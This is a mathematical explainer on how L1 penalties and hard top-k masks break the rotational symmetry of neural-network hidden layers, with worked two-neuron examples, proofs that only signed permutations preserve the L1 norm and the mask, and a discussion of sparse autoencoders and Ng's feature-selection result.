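# Why L1 penalties and hard top-k selection break the rotational symmetry of hidden layers

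## What it means for a hidden layer to have a privileged basis

The hidden layers of a neural network are the layers between its input and its output. For each input, a hidden layer produces d numbers, the hidden activations, which form a vector h in d-dimensional space. Each coordinate of h is one neuron. A privileged basis is a set of directions in that space that the architecture or the training objective treats differently from rotated ones. Only some layers have one. This matters to anyone who tries to understand a network by looking at its neurons one at a time, because in a layer without a privileged basis the neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes.

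L1 penalties and top-k masks, which are used to keep activations sparse (mostly zero), can give a hidden layer a privileged basis. An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values. A top-k mask keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Both act on the individual coordinates of h, so their effects depend on the choice of axes.

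The features a layer represents need not line up with its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the word "feature" for an interpretable property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and models it as a direction in the hidden space. If the features have values s₁, s₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, …, then the hidden vector is h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …. A feature is aligned when its direction lies along the coordinate axis of a single neuron. In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, researchers find a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", and there is no reason to expect the difference to fall on one coordinate.

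### Why a linear layer has no special axes

The simplest case is a network of two layers with no activation function between them, y = W₂W₁x. The encoder W₁ produces the hidden activations h = W₁x, and the decoder W₂ reads them. Take any invertible d × d matrix A, replace the encoder by AW₁ and replace the decoder by W₂A⁻¹. The hidden activations become Ah, and the output is

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x,

because A⁻¹ cancels A. The function is the same for every input, although each neuron now computes something else. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this symmetry for linear networks with biases too: a bias in the hidden layer only has to be multiplied by A as well. Weight settings that differ in this way are equivalent solutions. There are infinitely many of them, and a loss that depends only on the output has the same value at each.

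Plain gradient descent does not favor one basis over another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) explains that rotating the hidden layers of a deep linear network rotates the gradient along with the weights. A training run that starts from rotated weights therefore follows a rotated path to a rotated solution.

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ = I, so the term includes reflections. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, whereas a general invertible matrix A can also stretch or shrink the activations. If A = 0.01·I, for example, the activations shrink to a hundredth of their size, and the decoder weights grow a hundredfold to keep the output the same. An L1 penalty on the activations would also fall to a hundredth of its value, even though no direction has changed. A fair comparison between bases therefore needs a fixed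 scale, which rotations preserve.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, an identity encoder and the decoder W₂ = (2, 1), so that y = 2h₁ + h₂. Let Q have the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees. The rotated encoder is Q, and the rotated decoder is W₂Qᵀ = (0.4, 2.2). For the input (5, 0), the original network has h = (5, 0) and y = 10. The rotated network has h = (3, 4) and y = 0.4·3 + 2.2·4 = 10. The rotation leaves the output unchanged but spreads the signal from one neuron across both.

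| Input | Network | h | Output | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Output with a top-1 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | original | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | rotated | (3, 4) | 10 | 7 | 25 | 8.8 |
| (4, 3) | original | (4, 3) | 11 | 7 | 25 | 8 |
| (4, 3) | rotated | (0, 5) | 11 | 5 | 25 | 11 |

Some rotations leave the set of axes unchanged. A signed permutation does this because it only reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. There are 2ᵈ·d! signed permutations for d neurons, or eight for two neurons. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and so are their signs in a linear layer, so a mechanism can single out a basis only up to a signed permutation.

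### Penalties on activations, penalties on weights, and masks

The L1 activity penalty adds to the task loss λ times the average, over inputs, of the sum of absolute activations. With mean squared error as the task loss, the total cost is

average of ‖target − y‖² + λ · average of (|h₁| + … + |h_d|).

In the example, the L1 penalty for the input (5, 0) is 5λ in the original network and 7λ in the rotated one, where λ is the penalty weight, even though both networks produce the same output.

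The squared L2 activity penalty replaces the absolute values with h₁² + … + h_d², which is the squared length of h. Rotations don't change length, so the penalty is 25λ in every row of the table. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the consequence for two-layer linear networks. Among all the weight settings that reach the lowest possible error, those that minimize the squared activations plus the squared decoder weights have the same hidden activations up to an orthogonal matrix. Minimizing the squared weights of both layers instead leaves the same freedom. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the same restriction for linear networks of any depth. Every invertible change of hidden basis leaves the loss alone unchanged, but once a squared L2 penalty on the weights is added, only the orthogonal changes remain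 free. These can rotate or reflect a layer but can't stretch it.

A top-k mask keeps the k largest coordinates of h (by value or by absolute value, which agree when no activation is negative) and sets the others to zero before decoding. With k = 1, the rotated network in the example outputs 8.8 for the input (5, 0), where the original outputs 10. Because the mask is part of the architecture, a rotation now changes the function, and the two networks are no longer equivalent solutions. An L1 penalty changes the training loss but not the function that a given set of weights computes, so rotating the finished network, decoder included, would not change its outputs.

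An L1 penalty on the encoder weights can favor a different network than an L1 penalty on the activations. The weight penalty is the sum of the encoder's absolute entries, which is 2 for the identity matrix and 2.8 for Q, whatever the inputs are. The activation penalty depends on the inputs. It is lower for the original network when the input is (5, 0) and lower for the rotated network when the input is (4, 3). If every input were (4, 3), the activation penalty would favor the rotated network, while the weight penalty would favor the original. An L1 weight penalty also depends on the input's axes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) makes this point about the first layer of a network, where L1 regularization of the weights depends on the input's coordinate system and L2 regularization does not.

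### The definition and its warning

Elhage and colleagues define a privileged basis with a change-of-basis argument. If one multiplied a word embedding by a random linear transformation M and applied M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model would be identical but its basis dimensions would be entirely different, so they call such a basis non-privileged. They call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate. The definition used here is slightly broader and includes the training objective, because that is where an L1 penalty appears. Elhage and colleagues also tend to reserve "neuron" for the directions of a privileged basis. Calling every coordinate a neuron is more convenient when asking whether the layer has a privileged basis at all.

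Their main model starts without one. It encodes x as h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU acts on the output, so the hidden layer itself stays linear. The same matrix W serves as encoder and decoder, which narrows the freedom: replacing W by AW turns WᵀW into WᵀAᵀAW, and any rotation leaves this product unchanged, whereas a stretch in general does not. To give the model a privileged basis, they write, there are at least two ways: add an activation function to the hidden layer, or apply L1 regularization to it. They took up the activation function and left L1 as a remark. The penalty comes back later in the paper for a related purpose. Adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, they write, removes superposition from their toy models at the price of a higher loss. (Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions, which forces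 the features into directions that are not all at right angles.)

"Toy Models of Superposition" notes that a privileged basis is the minimum condition for asking whether features align with it, but does not guarantee that they do. The paper tests this with a network that reconstructs ten features through a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. The results come from the best of 1,000 trained models at each level of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the solutions shifted from neurons that each represent one feature to neurons that mix several, even though the architecture, and therefore the privileged basis, stayed the same.

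Conversely, training can make particular axes special even when the network's function singles out none. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the vector that the layers of a transformer language model read from and write to. They first replaced the model's normalization step with one that works identically in any rotated basis. Rotating the whole network by a random matrix then had only a tiny effect on the test loss, so its function singled out no axes. Training had still produced unusually large values on particular coordinates, which they tentatively attribute to the Adam optimizer. Finding special axes in a layer therefore doesn't establish that a penalty or a mask caused them.

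### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that an L1 penalty or a top-k mask "creates a privileged basis" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, a hidden layer has a privileged basis when an L1 penalty or top-k selection breaks the rotational symmetry of the objective, considered as a general rule rather than on a particular data set. One vector and one rotation are enough to show this. Rotating (5, 0) to (3, 4) raises the L1 penalty from 5λ to 7λ and changes the output under a top-1 mask from 10 to 8.8.

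The claim that the device selects a particular basis is stronger than the claim that it breaks rotational symmetry. It means that, for the data at hand, one basis has a lower total loss than all the rotated ones, apart from signed permutations. A device can break the symmetry without selecting a basis, because the data may have a symmetry that makes the average loss the same in every basis. Suppose the inputs to the two-neuron linear layer lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1. The absolute activation of each neuron then averages 2/π in every rotated basis, so the average L1 penalty is always 4λ/π, or about 1.27λ. If the data are instead the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the penalty after a rotation through the angle φ is λ(|cos φ| + |sin φ|). This rises from λ when the points lie on the axes to about 1.41λ at 45 degrees, so the same penalty now selects the basis aligned with the points.

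Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, derived both results for a closely related layer of ReLU neurons whose preferred directions are evenly spaced around the circle. Four such neurons form two opposite pairs, and the activations in each pair sum to an absolute value, so the formula is the same. The paper also reports training networks with 15 hidden neurons under an L1 penalty. All but four neurons became inactive, but the penalty still did not fix the orientation of those four, so sparse activity is poor evidence that a penalty has selected a basis.

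Larger networks, where the activation function breaks the symmetry, show a similar gap between ruling out most bases and leaving only one. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) applied random rotations to the layers of a trained image classifier, froze the rotated layers and retrained the later ones. The network performed about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the later layers could not work with an arbitrary basis. But networks that started from different random weights did not end up with matching neurons, even after the best possible reordering, so many usable bases evidently remain.

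The basis that an L1 penalty selects need not be the basis of the features people care about, although they usually want to claim that it is. Suppose the two-neuron layer receives only the inputs (4, 3) and (3, −4), equally often. The penalty on each is 7λ in the original basis and 5λ in the rotated one. No basis gives a lower penalty, since a vector of length 5 always has coordinates whose absolute values sum to at least 5. The penalty therefore selects the rotated basis, with one neuron for each input pattern. If the two input coordinates are, say, a temperature and a pressure, someone who hoped for a neuron that tracks each will find both quantities mixed in both neurons. The penalty has still worked correctly, because it picked the directions that make these data sparse.

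We can decide these claims in order for a given layer, its sparsity device and its data. Whether the symmetry is broken depends only on the device and can be checked with pencil and paper. Deciding whether a basis is selected also requires knowing the input distribution, the rule that fixes the layer's scale and, for L1, the penalty weight. We then compute how much the total training objective rises when we rotate away from the candidate basis. If the candidate is the aligned basis, this difference is the penalty gap. Whether the selected basis matches the features can only be tested against a list of features drawn up beforehand, because otherwise anything the neurons represent will look like a success.

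## Finding which rotations change an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty can rule out a rotation only if the rotation changes the penalty's value. We can find these rotations by looking at which activation vectors have the same penalty. The L2 norm of an activation vector h is its length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors whose norm is at most 1. A rotation preserves the norm of every vector exactly when it maps this ball onto itself.

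For two neurons, the L2 ball is a disc, which any rotation leaves unchanged. The L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which is unchanged by a quarter turn but not by a turn of 20 degrees. With three neurons the L1 ball is an octahedron, and with d neurons it has 2d corners, at plus and minus 1 on each axis.

### How much a rotation can change the penalty

When a vector of length 1 is rotated by an angle θ from one axis toward another, its L1 norm is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, the same formula we used for the four points on the axes. The square of this norm is 1 + |sin 2θ|, so the norm reaches its maximum of √2 when the vector is halfway between two axes. The rotation that took (5, 0) to (3, 4) multiplied the penalty by 1.4, close to √2, the largest factor possible for any rotation of two neurons.

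With d neurons, the L1 norm of an activation vector h of length 1 lies between 1 and √d. The squared L1 norm is the sum of squares, which equals 1, plus 2|hᵢ||hⱼ| for each pair of neurons. These pair terms are never negative and are all zero only when a single neuron is active, so the norm is 1 only in that case. The norm reaches √d when all d activations have the same absolute value. If k activations have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, the norm is √k, so the squared ratio of L1 norm to length is a rough count of the neurons that share the signal. This squared ratio is 1 for (5, 0) and 1.96 for (3, 4).

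Random directions are much closer to the top of this range than to the bottom. In a wide layer, each coordinate of a random unit vector behaves roughly like a normal variable with variance 1/d, whose absolute value averages √(2/(πd)). Adding up d of these gives about √(2d/π). For d = 768 that is about 22.1, against a maximum of 27.7. (The approximation is poor for very small layers. With two neurons it gives 1.13, while the exact average is 4/π, or 1.27.)

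The standard deviation around this average is small, approaching √(1 − 3/π), or about 0.21, as d grows. A random rotation of a 768-neuron layer therefore multiplies the penalty on a single-neuron activation by about 22 but barely changes the penalty on an activation that already points in a typical direction. Someone who tested a random rotation on a layer with activations of the second kind could wrongly conclude that rotations don't affect the penalty.

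### Only signed permutations preserve the L1 norm

If a rotation Q preserves the L1 norm of every vector, it must be a signed permutation. Q sends the axis vector e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0) to its own first column, so that column has L1 norm 1. It also has Euclidean length 1 because Q is a rotation. Only a vector with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, has both. The same argument applies to every other column. The columns of a rotation are at right angles, so no two can have their nonzero entry in the same position.

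The corners of the ball give a second proof, which covers every linear map and not just rotations. Call a point of the ball a corner if it is not the midpoint of two other points of the ball. The vectors ±eᵢ are corners of the L1 ball. If e₁ were the midpoint of u and v, for instance, the first coordinates of u and v would have to add up to 2. Neither can exceed 1, so both equal 1, which leaves nothing for the other coordinates and makes u and v equal to e₁. No other point is a corner. A point with two nonzero coordinates is the midpoint of two points that we get by moving a little size from one coordinate to the other and back the other way. (Points with a single nonzero coordinate smaller than 1, and the origin, are midpoints of points on an axis.)

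A linear map that preserves the L1 norm sends the L1 unit ball onto itself. The map is invertible, because it can't send a nonzero vector to zero, and it sends midpoints to midpoints, so it must send corners to corners. Each column of its matrix is therefore some ±eⱼ, and no two columns use the same axis. So any linear map that preserves the L1 norm is a signed permutation, and therefore a rotation.

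The corners also explain why there are 2ᵈ·d! signed permutations. The first column can be any of the 2d corners, the second any of the 2d − 2 that are not on the same axis, and so on down to 2. That makes 48 for three neurons and about 3.7 billion for ten. These signed permutations are isolated, so no small rotation takes us from one to another. Rotations of d neurons can vary continuously in d(d − 1)/2 independent directions, which is 294,528 for d = 768, and requiring the L1 norm of every vector to stay the same removes all of them.

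Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) make the same distinction between continuous and discrete symmetry in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, a survey of optimization problems with many equivalent solutions. They class linear networks as having rotational symmetry and sparse dictionary learning as having discrete symmetry. Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions such that each data point is a mixture of only a few of them. The directions correspond to decoder columns, and the mixing coefficients to hidden activations. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that when an L1 penalty acts on the coefficients, any solution can still be reordered and have its signs flipped, provided the directions and the coefficients change together.

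The theorem requires the norm to stay the same for every vector. More rotations can preserve the L1 norm on a particular set of activations, because the norm is the sum of the coordinates wherever they are all non-negative. With three neurons, a rotation about the diagonal (1, 1, 1) takes (16, 9, 2) to (12, 14, 1). Both have coordinate sum 27 and squared length 341, so the penalty is 27λ either way, although this rotation is not a signed permutation. If every activation vector has coordinates well above zero, small rotations about this diagonal leave the penalty unchanged. The penalty changes when a rotation makes some coordinate negative.

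A wider layer allows another change that does not increase the L1 penalty. *Ranges of Extremal Processes and Heavy-Tailed Random Walks* (2025) includes a proof that a linear map preserves the L1 norm exactly when its columns have L1 norm 1 and no two columns have nonzero entries in the same row. If the layer has spare neurons, such a map can split one activation of 5 into two of 2.5. If both have the original decoder weight, the output and the L1 penalty stay the same. An L1 activity penalty alone therefore does not ensure that each feature uses only one neuron. The split is not a rotation, because it reduces the squared length from 25 to 12.5.

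### Why L2 is the only exception

The L1 norm is not unusual in singling out the axes. The Lp norm is (|h₁|^p + … + |h_d|^p)^(1/p), and for every p from 1 upwards except 2, only signed permutations preserve it. *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms*, a mathematics blog post, states the theorem and includes the limiting case p = ∞, where the norm is the largest absolute coordinate. For finite p, the proof in *Ranges of Extremal Processes* rests on one expression in two numbers a and b:

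|a + b|^p + |a − b|^p − 2|a|^p − 2|b|^p.

When p = 2, multiplying out the squares shows that |a + b|ᵖ + |a − b|ᵖ − 2|a|ᵖ − 2|b|ᵖ is zero for all a and b. At any other p, the expression has one fixed sign and is zero only if a or b is zero. For p = 1, for example, it equals −2 times the smaller of |a| and |b|. Now suppose a map preserves the Lp norm, and let a and b be the entries of two of its columns in the same row. Because the map preserves the norms of eᵢ, eⱼ, eᵢ + eⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ, the expression must sum to zero over all rows. Since the terms all have the same sign, each one must be zero. So two columns never have nonzero entries in the same row, which means a square matrix must be a signed permutation.

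But a norm can single out the axes without giving them the lowest penalty. In *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that among vectors of length 1, those on an axis have the smallest L1 norm and the largest L4 norm. They therefore maximize the L4 norm to find sparse directions. If we instead used the L4 norm as a penalty and kept the length of each activation vector fixed, the penalty would be lowest when all neurons had activations of equal magnitude.

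### The sideways part of the gradient

Training follows gradients, so the direction of each penalty's gradient also matters. The gradient of the squared L2 norm is 2h, which points along h, so a step against it shortens h without turning it. The gradient of the L1 norm is sign(h), which has 1 for each positive coordinate and −1 for each negative one. A step against it reduces the absolute value of every nonzero coordinate by the same amount. Starting from (4, 3), steps of size 1 lead to (3, 2), then (2, 1), then (1, 0). The angle to the first axis shrinks from 36.9 degrees to 33.7, then 26.6, then 0.

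We can split sign(h) into a part parallel to h and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part is h times its L1 norm divided by its squared length. For h = (4, 3), this is 7/25 · (4, 3) = (1.12, 0.84), so the perpendicular part is (1, 1) − (1.12, 0.84) = (−0.12, 0.16). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so with the length held fixed it increases the first activation and decreases the second.

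The sideways part is zero exactly when all nonzero coordinates have the same size, because sign(h) is then a multiple of h. If we rotate h slightly in the plane of two active neurons i and j, the L1 norm changes at a rate of ||hᵢ| − |hⱼ|| per radian, which is 1 for (4, 3). Rotating h toward the axis of the larger coordinate lowers the norm.

A direction with no sideways part can still be unstable. Zhang and colleagues show this for a single vector of length 1, using the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and grows like the absolute value further out. The only minima are the signed axis vectors. Equal-sized mixtures of several axes also have zero slope, but any small imbalance within the mixture lowers the function's value. A mixture of k axes has k − 1 independent downhill directions, so gradient descent stays there only if the balance is exact.

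All the activation vectors come from the same encoder W₁, so a layer can't turn each one separately. The gradient of the L1 penalty with respect to W₁ is λ times the average of sign(h)xᵀ, so the sideways pushes from different inputs add up and can cancel, depending on the data. For the squared L2 penalty, the gradient is 2λ times W₁ times the average of xxᵀ. Under this penalty, an update from one input can turn another input's activation through the shared weights. But if we rotate the hidden layer first, the whole update rotates with it, so this turning doesn't depend on the neuron axes.

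### What the corner does

The graph of |h₁| has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, but a penalty can break the symmetry without a corner. The L4 norm raised to the fourth power is smooth everywhere, as Zhai and colleagues note, and so is a squared L2 penalty with a different coefficient for each neuron. The corner affects how the penalty changes very close to an axis, as we can see by turning a vector of length 1 away from the first axis.

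| Angle from the first axis | L1 norm | Sum of squares | h₁² + 2h₂² | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1° | 1.0017 | 1 | 1.000003 | 0.999994 |
| 1° | 1.0173 | 1 | 1.0003 | 0.9994 |
| 10° | 1.158 | 1 | 1.030 | 0.942 |
| 45° | 1.414 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For a small angle θ in radians, the L1 norm is about 1 + |θ|, so going from 1 degree to 0.1 degrees reduces its excess over 1 by a factor of ten. The smooth penalty h₁² + 2h₂² is about 1 + θ², so the same step reduces its excess by a factor of a hundred. The smooth penalty has the larger excess at 45 degrees, but at 1 degree the L1 norm's excess is more than fifty times larger.

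This matters when turning away from the axis would lower the task loss. Suppose a small turn θ lowers the task loss by 0.02·θ, and the penalty weight is 0.1. The L1 penalty rises by about 0.1·|θ|, which exceeds the reduction in task loss, so the best angle is exactly zero. Under the smooth penalty, the total change is 0.1·θ² − 0.02·θ, which is smallest at θ = 0.1, almost 6 degrees off the axis. Even a weak slope in the task loss moves the smooth minimum a little, but the L1 minimum stays at zero until the slope exceeds a threshold. Averaged over a whole data set, the L1 penalty still rises linearly only if some neurons are exactly zero on a share of the inputs while others are active, which depends on the data.

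The same corner also produces exact zeros in single activations. Suppose the task loss is (h − a)², which is lowest at h = a. Adding λ|h| moves the best activation toward zero by λ/2, or to exactly zero if |a| is at most λ/2. Adding λh² moves it to a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. With λ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the best activation is 0 under the L1 penalty and about 0.133 under the squared one. In a linear layer, activations can't be set freely because h = W₁x, so a neuron is exactly zero on an input only if its row of the encoder W₁ is orthogonal to that input.

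Plain gradient descent may not reach these zeros. With a fixed step size, an activation affected only by the penalty can go from 0.3 to 0.1 and then alternate between −0.1 and 0.1. The Huber function avoids the jump in slope by rounding off the corner, but this makes the increase in penalty from a very small misalignment quadratic again. *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (2018) instead keeps the L1 norm and uses a gradient method adapted to corners. The task is to recover an unknown rotation from sparse Gaussian features that have been passed through it. The paper shows that, with enough samples, the L1 objective has a benign shape for this search with high probability.

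### L2 penalties with and without a privileged basis

Whether a corner in a penalty singles out a basis depends on where the corner is. The unsquared L2 norm, ‖h‖, has a corner only at the origin, and its value depends only on the length of h, so it privileges no basis. Suppose the task loss is ‖h − a‖² with a = (4, 3), and the penalty weight λ is 2. The penalty λ‖h‖ shortens the best h from length 5 to 4, giving (3.2, 2.4), which points in the same direction as a. The L1 penalty gives (3, 2), which points in a different direction. If a were no longer than 1, the unsquared L2 penalty would set both activations to zero together. It can switch off a whole layer for some input, but it can't selectively switch off one neuron while leaving the others on.

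The squared L2 penalty also breaks rotational symmetry if the neurons have unequal coefficients. For example, the penalty h₁² + 2h₂² is 25 at (5, 0), 41 at (3, 4) and 50 at (0, 5), although all three activations have the same length. Its unit ball is an ellipse, which has no corners. When all coefficients differ, the only rotations that preserve the penalty are sign flips, so swapping two neurons changes it. Neurons that share a coefficient can still rotate freely among themselves.

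This penalty selects the principal directions of the activations, familiar from principal component analysis. Its average depends only on the mean square of each neuron, and is lowest when the direction with the largest mean square is on the neuron with the smallest coefficient, the next largest on the neuron with the next smallest, and so on. The activations need not be sparse in these directions. For the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the average of h₁² + 2h₂² is 1.5 in every rotated basis, but the L1 penalty selects the axes. Experiments with unequal coefficients therefore test a different mechanism from L1.

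### Ng's result about input features

The best-known result that connects L1 penalties with rotations concerns the inputs of a model rather than its hidden layers. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of the input features. The penalty there applies to the weights. Ng calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all training and test inputs by the same matrix leaves its predictions unchanged. (His rotations exclude reflections.)

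Logistic regression with a squared L2 penalty is rotationally invariant. If M is the rotation, w the weight vector and x an input vector, then (Mw)ᵀ(Mx) = wᵀx, and Mw has the same length as w. So for every solution on the original data, the rotated data have a solution with the same predictions and the same penalty. With an L1 penalty, rotating the weights still preserves the predictions but can change the penalty, because Mw can have a different L1 norm from w. Ng lists L1-penalized logistic regression among the algorithms that are not rotationally invariant.

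When only a few of n input features matter, a rotationally invariant algorithm can need far more training data than one with an L1 penalty. Ng proves that the number of examples L1-penalized logistic regression needs in this case grows only with the logarithm of n. He also shows that for any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem with a single relevant feature that takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. Such an algorithm must do equally well whether the label depends on feature 1 or on some arbitrary direction, so it needs as much data as it would to learn an arbitrary direction. In Ng's experiment with one relevant feature and 100 training examples, the error with the L2 penalty quickly approached 0.5, the level of guessing, as the number of features rose toward 1,000, while the error with the L1 penalty stayed very low.

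Ng's input axes are measured quantities, so they have a meaning before training starts, unlike the axes of a hidden layer. He also assumes that only a few of the inputs matter. His theorems are about prediction from limited data, whereas for a hidden layer we want to know which of many networks with identical predictions has the smallest L1 penalty.

A network's learning algorithm can be invariant to rotations of the inputs even if the network has a hidden layer with a privileged basis. Ng counts neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant algorithms, provided their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, confirm that this condition matters for fully connected networks. With independent Gaussian initial weights, the learning algorithm is invariant to every rotation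 of the inputs, but with independent non-Gaussian weights it is invariant only to permutations.

An L1 penalty on the first-layer weights depends on the input's axes, but Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) point out in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* that learning is still invariant to permutations of the inputs. They also show that without a penalty on the weights, any invertible linear change of the inputs makes no difference, as long as the inputs enter the model only through the product W₁x and the training loss has a single minimum.

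An L1 penalty on the hidden activations depends on the inputs only through the product W₁x. If we rotate each input x to Mx and replace the encoder W₁ with W₁Mᵀ, the hidden activations are still W₁MᵀMx = W₁x, so the penalty doesn't change. Rotating the hidden layer instead turns W₁x into QW₁x, which in general changes the penalty. An L1 activity penalty can therefore privilege a basis in the hidden layer, but it gives the input axes no special role.

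## Finding which rotations change a top-k mask, and what k controls

We start with a top-k mask that keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it turns (3, −1, 4) into (3, 0, 4). *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) uses this mask in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The encoder is linear and the decoder reuses its weights, so the mask is the only nonlinear step. When the mask keeps the same k neurons for two inputs, both pass through the same linear function. During training, the error signal flows back only through the neurons the mask kept.

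### The mask as a projection

The masked vector is the closest point to h among all vectors with at most k nonzero coordinates. For any choice of k coordinates that may be nonzero, the closest vector copies h on those coordinates, and its squared distance from h is the sum of the squares of h's other coordinates. That sum is smallest when we drop the d − k coordinates with the smallest absolute values.

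The vectors with at most k nonzero coordinates form a union of coordinate subspaces, one for each choice of k neurons. With three neurons, this union consists of the three axes if k = 1 and the three coordinate planes if k = 2. A rotation that moves this union also changes the mask, just as a rotation that moves the L1 ball changes the penalty.

Many implementations rank the raw values instead, so 2 ranks above −3, and set any selected negative values to zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that this version is also a projection, in this case onto the nonnegative vectors with at most k nonzero coordinates.

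### Which matrices commute with the mask

Write T for the mask. The original network outputs W₂T(h), and the rotated one outputs W₂QᵀT(Qh). The two agree for every decoder and every h exactly when T(Qh) = QT(h), that is, when Q commutes with the mask. For any k from 1 to d − 1, the only invertible matrices that do so are signed permutations multiplied by a common factor. (We leave ties aside for now.)

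Let A be an invertible matrix that commutes with T. If h has at most k nonzero coordinates, then T(h) = h, so T(Ah) = Ah, and Ah also has at most k nonzero coordinates. A therefore maps each k-dimensional coordinate subspace into the union of all such subspaces. The image of each subspace is also a k-dimensional subspace, and it fits into the union only if it is one of the coordinate subspaces. Because k is smaller than d, each axis is the intersection of all the k-dimensional coordinate subspaces that contain it. A must then map axes to axes, so it can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a nonzero factor.

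These factors must have the same absolute value because the mask depends on how the activations rank. Suppose A stretches neuron 1 more than neuron 2, and k − 1 other neurons have very large activations, so that the last place in the mask goes to the larger of neurons 1 and 2. If neuron 2 is larger by a tiny margin, the mask keeps neuron 2 before the stretch and neuron 1 after it, so A does not commute with T. A rotation preserves lengths, so the common absolute value is 1 and only the signed permutations remain, as with the L1 norm.

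Selecting by raw value also rules out sign flips. If A sent the first axis vector to a negative multiple of an axis vector, the mask would erase the result, because the zeros in the other positions rank higher. For three neurons, this leaves 6 of the 48 signed permutations. Zhu and colleagues object to selecting by raw value because one neuron can then represent only one end of a two-sided concept. In their language-model example, selecting by absolute value let a single neuron be positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

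Other nonlinearities preserve different symmetries of the hidden layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) derives those for the ReLU, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives those for tanh, an S-shaped activation function.

| Operation on the hidden layer | Invertible matrices that commute with it |
|---|---|
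| None (linear layer) | All |
| ReLU | Reorderings, with a separate positive factor for each neuron |
| Tanh | Reorderings and sign flips |
| Top-k by absolute value | Reorderings and sign flips, with one common factor |
| Top-k by raw value | Reorderings, with one common positive factor |

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons can have different scales. A top-k mask compares neurons with one another, so rescaling them by different factors can change which ones it selects. Shrinking all activations by the same factor leaves the selection unchanged, but it reduces an L1 penalty.

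### Changing the function or only the training objective

Most current top-k masks are in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of another trained model and reconstructs them from a few of its own hidden neurons, called latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) defines both a top-k version and an L1 version.

As the two-neuron example showed, rotating a trained layer changes the outputs of a masked network but not those of a linear network trained with an L1 penalty. The neuron directions in a top-k layer therefore remain different from other directions while the mask is in place. Removing the mask after training makes the function linear and rotationally symmetric again.

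A mask also leaves the surviving activations at full size, whereas an L1 penalty pulls every activation toward zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) studies reasoning in language models with sparse autoencoders, and it uses top-k for this reason.

The mask's output jumps at ties. With k = 1, the mask turns (3.01, 3) into (3.01, 0) and (3, 3.01) into (0, 3.01), so inputs about 0.014 apart give results about 4.26 apart. With the decoder (2, 1), the decoded output falls from 6.02 to 3.01. At an exact tie, (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally close to (3, 3), so the projection has two answers and the program has to pick one, for example by keeping the neuron with the lower index. The squared length that the mask discards does not jump, because the two candidates have equal size when they swap. A loss that depends only on this discarded length is therefore continuous as we rotate the layer.

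### How much a rotated layer loses

Suppose a layer has two neurons, k = 1, and an activation vector of length 1 at an angle θ from the nearest axis. The mask keeps the larger coordinate, cos θ, and discards sin θ. If the decoder rotates the result back, the squared error is sin²θ, which is zero on an axis and reaches its maximum of one half at 45 degrees. For d neurons, the mask keeps at least k/d of the squared length, and exactly k/d when all activations have the same absolute value.

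Up to 45 degrees, the mask's loss is sin²θ, which is also how much the smooth penalty h₁² + 2h₂² rises above its value on the axis. For small angles this is about θ², so at 1 degree the loss is only 0.0003, while the L1 norm rises by 0.0173. A mask therefore holds a single feature to its axis less firmly than an L1 penalty of weight 1 does, and a weak sideways pull from elsewhere in the loss can move the feature slightly off the axis.

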